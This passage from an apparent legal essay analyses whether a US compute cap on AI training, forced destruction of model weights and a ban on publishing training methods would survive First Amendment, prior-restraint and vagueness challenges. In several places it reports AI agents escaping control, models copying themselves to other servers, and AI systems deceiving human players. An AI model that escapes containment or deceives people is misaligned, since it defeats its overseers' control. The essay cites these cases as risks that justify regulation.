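A treaty would help the government justify the cap if a court decided that it burdens speech. If the United States had acted alone, OpenAI could argue that the cap made nobody safer, because a Chinese company would soon catch up. That argument is weaker under a treaty because Chinese companies stop too, so the same burden on American speech does more to make people safer.

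The government could also use the treaty to rule out milder alternatives. OpenAI might propose that Congress allow large training runs after safety tests. The government could answer that China will accept only a limit that inspectors can verify, so a testing law would leave Chinese companies free to train. The government should be able to prove this from the negotiations, for example by showing that its diplomats offered a testing regime and China refused.

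Opponents can object that this reasoning lets diplomats create compelling interests. Suppose China offered to end all frontier training if the United States made it a crime to criticize the Chinese Communist Party. The offer would be very valuable, and no milder law would secure it, but a court would surely strike the law down. A president could also ask a foreign government to demand a restriction the president already wanted.

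Courts could prevent this by asking whether a restriction would reduce the danger even if no foreign government had requested it. Clause 1 would pass, at least if very capable models are as dangerous as the government says, because an American model could cause harm whether or not China objected to it. Silencing the party's critics would fail, because it would not make any AI system safer. No court has adopted this test, but it fits *Boos*, where the government was trying to keep signs from offending foreign officials.

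The government should also not be able to define its interest as keeping its treaty promise. If it has promised to ban training above 10^25 operations, a law that does so fits that interest perfectly, and the court has nothing left to test. The interest has to be preventing dangerous AI, with the treaty as evidence of what will achieve that. The argument from reciprocity is then sound, but it would be much weaker if China withdrew or cheated. The statute would remain in force, but companies could challenge it again on the ground that it no longer prevented dangerous AI.

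### A reservation for an AI treaty

The Senate can keep the United States from promising something unconstitutional by attaching a reservation, which changes or excludes part of a treaty for that country. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires parties to prohibit propaganda for war and some advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred. The First Amendment protects much of that speech. When the Senate consented to the covenant in 1992, it added a reservation that Article 20 does not authorize or require the United States to restrict speech or association that the Constitution protects.

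*Reid* would have protected Americans even without the reservation. The reservation matters mainly to other governments, because a country normally cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. With the reservation, the United States does not breach the treaty by failing to ban hate speech.

A reservation for the AI treaty could use this wording:

> Nothing in this treaty requires or authorizes the United States to restrict speech, take property, conduct searches or do anything else in a way that its Constitution prohibits. If a final judgment of a United States court prevents the United States from carrying out an obligation, the United States will notify the other parties within 30 days and propose another way to achieve the same end. If the parties do not agree on an alternative within 180 days, any of them may suspend the corresponding obligation.

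The reference to a final judgment would stop a president from escaping the treaty merely by claiming it was unconstitutional. When the United States joined the Genocide Convention in the 1980s, it made a broader reservation that referred to the Constitution "as interpreted by the United States". Several European governments objected that they could not tell what the United States had promised.

China might have the same worry, since a ruling against clause 1 would remove the main American obligation. The last sentence of the draft therefore lets China resume training if American companies are allowed to. A reservation that covered only publications would be easier for China to accept, but it would leave the United States in breach if a court struck down the cap.

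In a treaty between two countries, a reservation works as a counteroffer, so the treaty takes effect only if the other country accepts the reservation. A treaty among many countries can forbid reservations. American negotiators would do better to write an exception for constitutional limits into the treaty itself, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for inspections.

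## Whether a limit on training restricts speech, and what test it must pass

American courts have ruled several times on whether computer code counts as speech. The leading cases involved people who wanted to publish or sell a program, and none involved a limit on how much computing someone may do. A court that followed them would probably hold that clause 1 of the sample statute either does not restrict speech or passes intermediate scrutiny. Clause 3, which requires companies to surrender or destroy weights they already hold, would be harder to defend.

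### Encryption software

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Its *source code*, the text that programmers write and read, filled fewer than four printed pages. A computer can't run source code until another program translates it into *object code*, a string of ones and zeros. The State Department treated Snuffle as a munition and told Bernstein he needed a license to export it. Later rules defined posting such code on the internet as an export.

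In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the license requirement for encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint on scientific expression. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers explain their ideas in source code much as economists use graphs. She found the requirement unlawful because officials had unlimited discretion, could delay indefinitely once they had referred an application to the president, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The government said it was concerned only with what the code did. Fletcher answered that expression does not lose its protection because it has a little functionality, since computers would soon obey spoken commands too. But she also wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she offered no opinion on object code. Judge T.G. Nelson dissented, reasoning that most people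 who want encryption code want to hide their messages, not discuss the code.

The opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* has no legal force. Chief Judge Hug withdrew it in September 1999, in an order of the same name, so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but that panel never ruled. Judges and lawyers still cite the opinion for its reasoning.

The law professor Peter Junger challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a license for an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Boyce Martin held for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The code's function matters later, when a judge weighs the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny. The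 court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules passed that test, because the government had just changed them.

An AI company could use *Bernstein* against a scheme in which officials approve training runs one at a time, such as Amodei's proposed power to block risky training, but even there the case offers limited help. Fletcher contrasted the export license with a building permit. An official might misuse a building permit against a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but building permits give officials too few chances to censor for courts to strike down the permit requirement in advance. A permit for a frontier run falls somewhere between the two, because the same few companies would have to apply repeatedly. Clause 1 avoids the problem by giving nobody discretion to grant or refuse permission.

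### From reading code to running it

The defendants in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) sold a program called Recurrence, which told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and advised customers to obey it "with no second-guessing". The Second Circuit held that the government could make the sellers register as trading advisors, because signals that people are supposed to follow mechanically do not engage anyone's mind, even if they consist of words. According to OpenJurist's copy of the opinion, the court also found that the order against the sellers went too far because it stopped them from distributing Recurrence as speech.

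The Second Circuit (2001) also considered whether code is speech in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a case about a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. It accepted that programmers communicate with each other in code, and that someone could write a novel in object code. But it reasoned that a program, unlike a recipe, can take effect at the click of a mouse, without anyone reading it and deciding to act, and can spread around the world. The court therefore treated code as part speech and part function. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the federal law against such programs, because the law targeted their ability to unlock DVDs.

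The judges in *Corley* also read *Vartuli* to mean that what a programmer communicates to the computer itself is never protected. This may be the remark in *Corley* that helps the government most, because running a training program consists almost entirely of giving instructions to chips.

### Printable guns

In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state any computer file that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes such files, including those for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. It had settled an earlier case over its files, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts, and it also sued New Jersey.

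The Third Circuit ruled for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on February 12, 2026. Judge Krause (2026) agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover purely functional code. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with musical scores, because playing music is always expressive, while code can perform a task without communicating anything to anyone. Anyone who claims protection must show what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. Defense Distributed had said little except that its files had scientific, artistic and political value, and it declined an offer to add details. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether gun files are speech.

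Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting First Amendment protection for code, even though the company lost. The ruling helps only companies that can explain what their code expresses.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court requested a response after New Jersey had declined to give one, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on November 25, and at the start of December the Court had not announced whether it would take the case. If the Court adopted the company's rule, AI developers would find it easier to get a First Amendment claim started, but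 they would still have to win under whatever level of scrutiny applied.

### Source code, training, weights and outputs

People often reduce these cases to the slogan "code is speech", which lumps together four things that an AI company deals with.

The source code of a training program is ordinary text, usually written in Python, and has the best claim to protection. Clause 1 doesn't restrict it. OpenAI could write the program for a run of 10^27 operations, print it and discuss it at a conference, as long as nobody ran it and clause 4 didn't list the method.

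Training is the act of running that program, and clause 1 forbids it above the cap. Under the reasoning in *Corley*, a developer who starts a training run is addressing a machine. The developer's best reply is that the law often protects the steps that produce speech. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), the Seventh Circuit ruled against an Illinois law that made it a crime to record police officers talking in public, because a ban on recording would defeat the right to publish the recording. A developer could make the same argument about training and a model's answers. The comparison works only if those answers are protected speech. Even then it is imperfect, because a recording is much more closely connected to what it records than a training run is to an answer the model gives a year later.

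Training produces weights, which Clause 3 covers directly. A developer who gives its weights to other researchers has a stronger speech claim than one who only loads them onto its own servers. If the Ohio university sent its weights to a colleague who wanted to study how the model works, it could argue that one expert was communicating with another, which is the use of code that *Corley* protects.

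The last of the four is the model's output. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib argues that a chatbot's answer is not the speech of its developer or its user, because usually neither has thought of it, just as a child's words are not the parents' speech. An AI system has no constitutional rights. But people have an interest in hearing the answers and in using the model as a tool for their own writing, so the First Amendment still applies, with weaker tests. Salib's argument fits chatbots better than novels written with heavy use of AI, because a novelist may select and rework every sentence.

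Outputs also differ in who receives them. A person reads a chatbot's answer and can disagree with it. When a model works as an agent, much of its output goes straight to another computer as a command, such as to open a file or send a payment, which looks more like Recurrence without the customer. The government's case therefore concerns speech less as it focuses more on agents.

### Numbers that nobody reads

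Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, applies the code cases to weights and concludes that weights are not speech. A programmer can quickly understand a few lines of Python, but even an expert learns nothing from reading several billion numbers without running the model or analyzing it with other software. People share weights mainly so that a computer can use them.

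Rozenshtein argues that weights don't count as speech just because experts can learn something from them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If learning from an object were enough to make it speech, everything would count as speech about itself.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that nobody writes the weights, since an automated process sets them. In other cases, the Supreme Court has asked whether conduct is meant to convey a particular message and whether people are likely to understand it. Raw weights fail both parts of that test. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise classifies sharing weights as conduct, and points out that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that people may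 steal or misuse.

These writers make exceptions. Rozenshtein accepts that someone might distribute weights to protest against AI regulation, in which case the First Amendment would apply but the government could still win. He also accepts that users may have a right to use a model, just as they have a right to play a video game even though its object code is not speech. He answers that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. That answer helps defend a limit on publishing weights, but not clause 3, under which the company would have to shut down the cloud service as well.

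### Replies from the developers' side

One reply comes from *Corley* itself, where the Second Circuit thought it irrelevant how easily people can understand a work. The court noted that experienced programmers can and do read object code, though Rozenshtein thinks they rarely do so in practice. The bigger problem with the reply is that a novel written in object code still has an author and a text that a reader could recover, whereas nobody put a text of that kind into a model's weights.

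Weights are also becoming easier to read. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, have found patterns that correspond to particular ideas and can strengthen or weaken them. Lawfare mentions one such project, in which leading experts needed months to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. A legal argument that depends on weights being unreadable will get weaker with time. But being readable does not make weights a message, just as a rock is not a message because a geologist can learn a great deal from it.

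The best reply builds on Özden's point that a company can deliberately train its values into a model, which undercuts the claim that developers don't want a model to say anything in particular. If a company spends months teaching a model to be honest about its mistakes, the model's honesty conveys something about the company's values. This argument is of little use against clause 1, because the company can train the same character into a model below the cap.

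### Laws that affect speakers by accident

Before choosing a test, the court would have to decide whether clause 1 requires First Amendment scrutiny at all. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials closed a bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the closure did not require First Amendment scrutiny, even though the store could no longer sell books there. It said scrutiny is required only if the conduct that led to the penalty was expressive, or if the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as Minnesota's ink tax did.

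OpenAI would rely on the second exception, which would reopen the argument over whether a cap that also covers weather models singles out speech. A judge might naturally avoid this dispute by assuming that the First Amendment applies and asking whether the cap survives anyway, as the Supreme Court did with TikTok.

### Draft cards and TikTok

Courts usually judge a law that restricts speech only incidentally by the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War, and a jury convicted him under a law against destroying draft cards. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Under its test, a law must be within the government's constitutional power, further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and burden speech no more than that interest requires. Later cases relaxed the last requirement, so a law now meets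 it if it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how much the Court can defer to the government under this kind of test when national security is at stake. Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. About 170 million Americans used the app, so the law threatened far more actual speech than clause 1 does. The justices unanimously upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, assuming without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They accepted the government's fear that China would use Americans' data for spying and blackmail. The government had not shown that China had already done so, but the justices found the prediction a reasonable inference from the evidence.

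A company challenging the cap would stress how it differs from the TikTok law. TikTok could have stayed in business under a new owner, while clause 1 gives OpenAI no way to train above the cap. The TikTok law also dealt with a company under a foreign adversary's influence, and the Court warned against reading its decision broadly. Before Congress acted, officials had spent years negotiating a milder arrangement with ByteDance, so they could explain why it would not work.

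### Power and purpose

The first element of *O'Brien*, that the regulation be within the government's constitutional power, is the easiest to satisfy. Congress can almost certainly regulate commercial training under the commerce power, and the treaty would be a second basis for regulating noncommercial training.

The third element, whether the government's purpose has to do with expression, depends on which harm the government wants to prevent. A model that breaks into a power grid or copies itself to another company's servers does harm without persuading anyone. *Corley* suggests that a law against that capability concerns function rather than expression. The same reasoning covers a model that designs a virus, although a company could object that instructions for making one are speech. Lawfare answers that courts already let governments restrict speech that forms part of a crime.

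Fears about persuasion are a riskier justification for the government. One of the "precursor" traits in the Sanders-Casar bill is the capacity to deceive humans. If Congress justified the cap by warning that powerful models would spread propaganda or change how people vote, it would be objecting to the effect of words on listeners, and a court could apply strict scrutiny. In *TikTok*, the government also argued that China might manipulate which videos people saw, but the Court did not have to rely on that argument because it found that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Drafters of the sample statute should make sure that the evidence about hacking, weapons and loss of control is enough to justify the cap by itself.

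### The evidence of danger

Preventing mass deaths is an important interest, so the dispute under the second element would be about proof. *Junger* quotes the Supreme Court's rule that the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law must reduce them "in a direct and material way".

The government would probably first cite the escape of OpenAI agents in July 2026, an actual failure of control at a leading developer. Without it, government lawyers would have only forecasts of such a failure. They could also cite Treasury Secretary Bessent's statement about cyberattacks with Chinese models and the developers' own warnings. Anthropic in particular would have difficulty arguing as a plaintiff that the risk is conjectural, because its chief executive has asked for a law against risky training.

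Salib collects older evidence, including studies in which AI systems invented chemical weapons, hacked websites and deceived human players in a strategy game. Some of this evidence would help challengers of a training limit. The chemical weapons result comes from Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022), who used a company's drug-discovery software on its own server. A compute cap would not have restricted that project.

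Skeptics would also say that the escape shows only that companies need better ways to contain and monitor agents, and that a rule requiring those would leave companies free to train models. They would add that one incident doesn't show that models become dangerous at 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Hundreds of millions of people have used models of that size or larger without civilization collapsing.

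The government could reply that the danger comes from models nobody has built yet, and that Congress need not wait for a disaster. *TikTok* supports this, since the Court accepted a prediction about what China might do. But the justices could rely on China's laws and its past theft of data, and experts disagree much more about what a model ten times larger than today's would do. Even so, the record would probably satisfy intermediate scrutiny, because the judge would only have to find Congress's prediction reasonable.

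### Where to set the cap

The number in clause 1 is the weakest part of the government's case under the last element. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. A cap of 10^26 would have missed all of these models. The lower cap in clause 1 might have caught them, depending on how far below 10^26 they were.

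A lower cap forbids more harmless work. At 10^24 operations, the figure in MIRI's draft, the law would forbid retraining even a model as modest as DeepSeek-R1. Better training methods also make the cap harder to choose every year. Suppose the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 in two years, and would then be legal under clause 1.

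A company could use these facts to argue that operations are a poor measure of danger, so the cap burdens safe models and misses risky ones. Missing some risky models would not make the cap unconstitutional, because under intermediate scrutiny Congress may deal with part of a problem. With any given method, more operations also still tend to produce a more capable model. Kaplan, who thinks better algorithms account for most recent progress, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

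A more serious objection is that the cap would also forbid safe models, but the test counts only the extra *speech* that a law burdens. Forbidding a harmless weather model probably burdens no speech, so the objection rests on harmless models that write, translate or draw. Their developers can still build smaller versions, and a court would have difficulty measuring the lost quality.

Congress might exempt weather and protein models because scientists need them. That would make the statute look more reasonable but could make it more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because a cap that applied mainly to language models would single out the models that produce speech. Exempting protein models could also undermine the statute's purpose, since they may be among the most useful for making a biological weapon. It would be safer to let any developer seek an exemption by showing that its model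 cannot do certain dangerous things, such as operate other computers without supervision, but that would bring back the official discretion that troubled Fletcher in *Bernstein*.

### If the cap is aimed at content

Strict scrutiny would apply if a court found that Congress had chosen the cap because of what large models say. The interest in preventing a catastrophe would still be compelling, but the government would need much better proof. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court rejected the state's studies because they showed a correlation between the games and aggression but did not prove that the games caused minors to act aggressively. A judge who required that kind of proof about future AI models would probably rule against the government.

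The government would also have to show that no milder restriction would work. A company could suggest that Congress allow large training runs in secure data centers and require safety tests before release. The government's best answer is that the tests come too late, because a thief could copy the weights as soon as training ends, and a system capable of escaping might do so before anyone tests it. The government would need evidence for both claims. Clause 2 would weaken its argument, since the international developer would presumably use the same precautions that the government calls inadequate.

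The government has won under demanding standards before, and *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is the best example. In *TikTok*, Justice Gorsuch doubted that intermediate scrutiny was the right test, but he thought the government's interest was compelling and the law suitably tailored. Both cases involved foreign groups or governments that officials had already identified as threats. If clause 1 were applied to a domestic company because of a danger that experts dispute, it would be more likely to fail strict scrutiny than to pass.

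### Weights that already exist

Clause 3 could fail even under intermediate scrutiny. The argument that tests come too late doesn't apply to a model that a company finished a year ago and has been selling since. Officials can examine that model, and if it is safe, destroying it protects nobody. The burden on speech is also easier to see, because the model already has users.

Congress could require the company to guard the weights and let customers use the model only through a monitored cloud service. To justify destroying the weights, the government would need to explain why guarding them is not enough. It might show that thieves have repeatedly beaten the best available security, or that people can use existing models to build more dangerous ones. A court might accept that explanation for the most capable models, but it would have trouble accepting it for every model trained with more than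 10^25 operations, including old ones that newer models below the cap already outperform.

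## Whether the ban can reach research papers, and how exactly it must be worded

Clause 4 of the sample statute bans publishing or passing on any training method on the Commerce Secretary's list. The government has a practical reason to want this because better methods make the cap easier to evade.

But clause 4 is much harder to defend than the cap. Researchers write papers for other people to read, and the clause restricts papers according to what they say, which makes it content-based. A court would therefore very probably apply strict scrutiny, even if it thought training had nothing to do with speech. If the government tried to stop a paper before publication, it would have to overcome an even stronger presumption against the restriction.

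### The treaty draft's rules on research

*Article VIII* of the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It restricts five kinds of research:

- better methods for creating frontier models, if they would make models more capable or AI more efficient
- training methods that are decentralized or suit consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

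A division of the international agency would classify each activity as controlled or banned and could help redraw the categories later. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and prevent anyone in their territory from doing banned research.

The draft also bars the governments themselves from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. It doesn't expressly require them to stop a private professor from publishing, though a government that must prevent the research would probably object to the paper. Clause 4 is milder in one respect, because it leaves people free to do the research.

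An American law that copied the whole article would face serious constitutional problems, because it could punish a mathematician who worked out a new theory of machine reasoning by hand and showed it to nobody. The restriction on methods for consumer hardware is easier to justify, because if people could train a frontier model on ordinary gaming computers, inspectors at large data centers would never find them.

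### Newspapers and prior restraint

Jay Near published a Minneapolis scandal sheet that accused officials of protecting gangsters, and a state court shut it down. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was an unlawful prior restraint. Anyone he had defamed could sue him afterwards, but the state could not stop him from publishing. The Court mentioned a few possible exceptions, including publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

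In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, 6–3. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, wanted proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. White added that the government might still be able to prosecute the newspapers after they published.

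White's point could help the government defend clause 4. If prosecutors charged a professor only after the paper appeared, they could argue that the case was an ordinary criminal prosecution, not a prior restraint. The professor would answer that the Secretary's list is itself an official order against publication. Either way, prosecution would be a poor substitute for stopping the paper, because foreign laboratories that had read it could still use the research.

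### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine said it would publish anyway, and the government sued.

Judge Robert Warren (1979) ruled for the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The defendants said Morland's information was already public, but the physicist Hans Bethe swore that the article described the hydrogen bomb's essential design and that some of its concepts did not appear in the public literature. Warren agreed with Bethe. He thought the article could save a medium-sized country time, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also takes a large industry and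 many skilled scientists. Only five countries had the bomb then, about 26 years after the first American test.

Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which people could later restore, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He also distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which were about past events and seemed likely to cause little more than embarrassment. In this case, Congress had also passed a law against disclosing the kind of information the article contained. Warren suggested mediation, then issued a preliminary injunction that covered only the technical passages.

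The case ended before a higher court could review the judge's reasoning. A newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1, 1979, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article as its November cover story.

Warren's opinion has limited weight as precedent, because a district judge's ruling does not bind other judges and this one decided only that the government was likely to win. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, is therefore generous in writing that the opinion still provides precedent for classification cases.

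The facts also favored the government unusually strongly, because everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do and few people knew how to make one. By contrast, most papers on training build on dozens of published ones, and rival laboratories often find the same method independently. Still, Warren didn't require the article to contain complete instructions. If a paper explained how to train a demonstrably dangerous model on gaming computers, the government could use his reasoning to argue that delaying others by even a year or two justified an injunction.

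### Restricted data and secret patents

Warren applied the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which protects *restricted data*. This means all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. A physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home would create restricted data without having seen a government document.

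The act makes it a crime to disclose restricted data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use the data that way. Clause 4 requires neither, so it would cover a professor who had good reason to think a listed method harmless. Congress could easily add such a requirement, and could also copy the 1954 act's policy of encouraging scientific exchange and declassifying information that poses no undue risk. But a "born secret" rule for AI would affect far more people than the nuclear one, because universities everywhere teach training methods.

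The Supreme Court has never decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. Mark and Scher explain that prosecutors avoid such cases partly because a trial could expose more secrets. When they do prosecute leaks of nuclear data, they often use espionage law instead.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 offers a narrower model. If a defense agency thinks an invention would endanger national security, the patent office can order the applicant to keep it secret, even if the government had no part in the work. Orders last up to a year, but officials can renew them. Inventors can seek compensation. According to the notes to *Article VIII*, officials have issued hundreds of orders covering cryptography patents. In 1978 they imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had invented a cipher device, but withdrew it after protests. The Supreme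 Court has also not ruled on whether these orders violate the First Amendment.

Even if the orders are valid, they do little to support clause 4, because a researcher who posts a paper online, unlike a patent applicant, is not asking the government for a valuable monopoly. The act would also not cover most frontier training methods, because companies tend to keep them as trade secrets rather than apply for patents.

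### Mark and Scher on classifying AI research

Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. They advise Congress to avoid blanket bans on research and to restrict only findings that pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They are more optimistic about licensing models, provided the law includes procedural safeguards.

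Their advice is sound, but their account of the law needs several corrections. They attribute Stewart's demanding test to the whole Supreme Court, although Warren correctly described it as the view of two justices. They mention the Atomic Energy Act's offense of intentional harm but omit the "reason to believe" offense that Warren relied on. They also say the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in *Bernstein*, but Judge Fletcher offered no opinion on it. MIRI's page for the project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), describes the analysis as a starting point in a field outside its team's expertise.

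Mark and Scher also wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential. The escape of OpenAI's agents has since weakened that point, but it doesn't show that any particular paper would cause a disaster.

Their warning about speed matters for clause 4, because the Secretary would have to update the list often. A major federal rule can need up to 90 days of White House review, then a month or more of public comment, then another review of up to 90 days. The agency needs separate approval to collect information from ten or more companies. Mark and Scher say this can take 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. That would be reasonable for a safety test, but it would make clause 4 harder to defend. A list that an official can extend overnight, without hearing objections, looks more like censorship.

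### Permits and the film censors

Congress could require a permit to publish sensitive methods instead of banning their publication outright. The leading case on such schemes is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. The state conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the scheme could delay a film for too long and left exhibitors to challenge the censors in court. Under *Freedman*, the censor must either grant a license within a short, fixed time or go to court and prove that the film is not protected by the First Amendment. The court must then decide promptly.

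These safeguards would apply in full if researchers had to submit papers to the Commerce Department. Suppose the department had 30 days to object to a professor's paper. If it missed the deadline, the professor could publish. If it objected in time, the government would bear the burden of persuading a judge that publication was dangerous.

A permit for a training run is different because officials might consider only the number of operations and the building's security. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), advocates of legal marijuana challenged a permit requirement for park events with more than fifty people. The Court held that *Freedman* did not apply because the requirement did not depend on what anyone said. Officials still needed clear standards, and applicants had to be able to challenge a refusal in court.

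Permission to release a finished model is harder to classify. According to Roll Call, the Sanders-Casar bill would require companies to submit plans before development and get federal approval before deployment. Officials who refused approval because a model could break into computers would be judging what it does, but a court might regard them as censors if they refused because it gave dangerous answers. Mark and Scher would make the government justify a refusal in either case. The law may not require that, since three justices in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) would have dropped this safeguard for business licenses that don't depend on the content of particular works. Including it anyway would make little difficulty for the government if it had good evidence.

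Due process also limits how officials can take away a company's license. Mark and Scher expect courts to require a hearing first, except in an emergency. They compare such an emergency to one where health officers seize spoiled food before it makes anyone ill.

### Crimes that nobody can recognize

Due process also requires Congress to define crimes clearly enough that ordinary people can tell what a law forbids, and police and prosecutors are not left to decide that for themselves. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court saw no such problem in laws that have juries assess how risky a defendant's actual conduct was.

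The early summary by Sanders and Casar would fail this test in places. It defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. It leaves unclear whether "human" means an average adult or a specialist, and how many tasks make a broad range. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as a person, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor might treat that remark as an admission that Astra met the bill's definition, while other experts would say that it fell short.

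The words "can easily be modified" are worse, because other people's discoveries can change what they cover. Suppose a start-up releases a modest model in January, and in June someone else publishes an easy way to bring it up to human level. If the start-up still offers the unchanged model in July, it is deploying a superintelligence under this definition, and its staff could face 20 years in prison.

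The introduced bill's definition, as Stan describes it, is narrower because a system must beat humans in most domains or tasks. But "most" means little without a list of tasks, since one drafter might count arithmetic as a single task and another as a thousand. The bill's alternative definition, based on the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is easier to understand but almost impossible to test safely.

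The bill's recklessness requirement would help the government somewhat, because it protects developers who didn't know they were close to the legal limit. Even so, a court would probably refuse to enforce the "easily modified" wording if Congress restored it. The rest of the definition might survive in a case against a company that boasted of having built a superintelligence, since defendants whose conduct a law clearly covers usually can't argue that it is too vague when applied to others.

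Clause 4 has a separate notice problem. If the Secretary's list of methods is precise and public, foreign laboratories can learn from it which methods work. If the list is secret, the professor can't know what the law forbids. Broad public descriptions, such as "improvements to the methods used to create frontier models", avoid both problems but could cover much of the work in a university's machine learning department. Courts are also stricter about vagueness when a law restricts speech.

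### A clear number or a description of the danger

The compute cap in clause 1 gives much better notice, because a company can estimate the operations in a run before starting it. An earlier U.S. Senate bill also sets a numerical threshold, written out as a one followed by twenty zeros, for the theoretical computing capacity of the data centers it covers.

The law would still need to specify whether a low-precision operation counts the same as any other, since a chip can perform more of them in the same time. It should also specify whether abandoned training attempts and the computation that produced the training data count. Someone who downloads a model may be unable to find out how much training it has had, but clause 1 punishes only knowing violations.

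But the number is only a proxy for danger. In its announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders promised to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control". That phrase is closer to what people fear, but it is much too vague to define a crime.

Drug law faces the same trade-off. The Controlled Substances Act lists banned drugs by name, which is clear, but chemists can evade the list by slightly changing a molecule. In 1986 Congress therefore also banned substances "substantially similar" to listed ones. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness objection to this law partly because prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew. A ban on dangerous AI capabilities could include a similar requirement, but it would still be vaguer than the drug law, which gives a jury two substances to compare.

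Congress could also make it a crime only to disobey a written order. Companies would report any training run above a modest number of operations and let officials test the model. If they found a specified capability, such as breaking into protected networks unaided, the officials would order the company to stop using the model. Nobody would have to guess whether a model was illegal. The company would need a chance to contest the order, and *Freedman*'s safeguards might apply if the order depended on the content of the model's output. The tests would come too late for a model that escaped during training, so Congress would have reason to keep the fixed cap for the largest runs and use these orders below it.

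## Whether the government must pay the companies it stops

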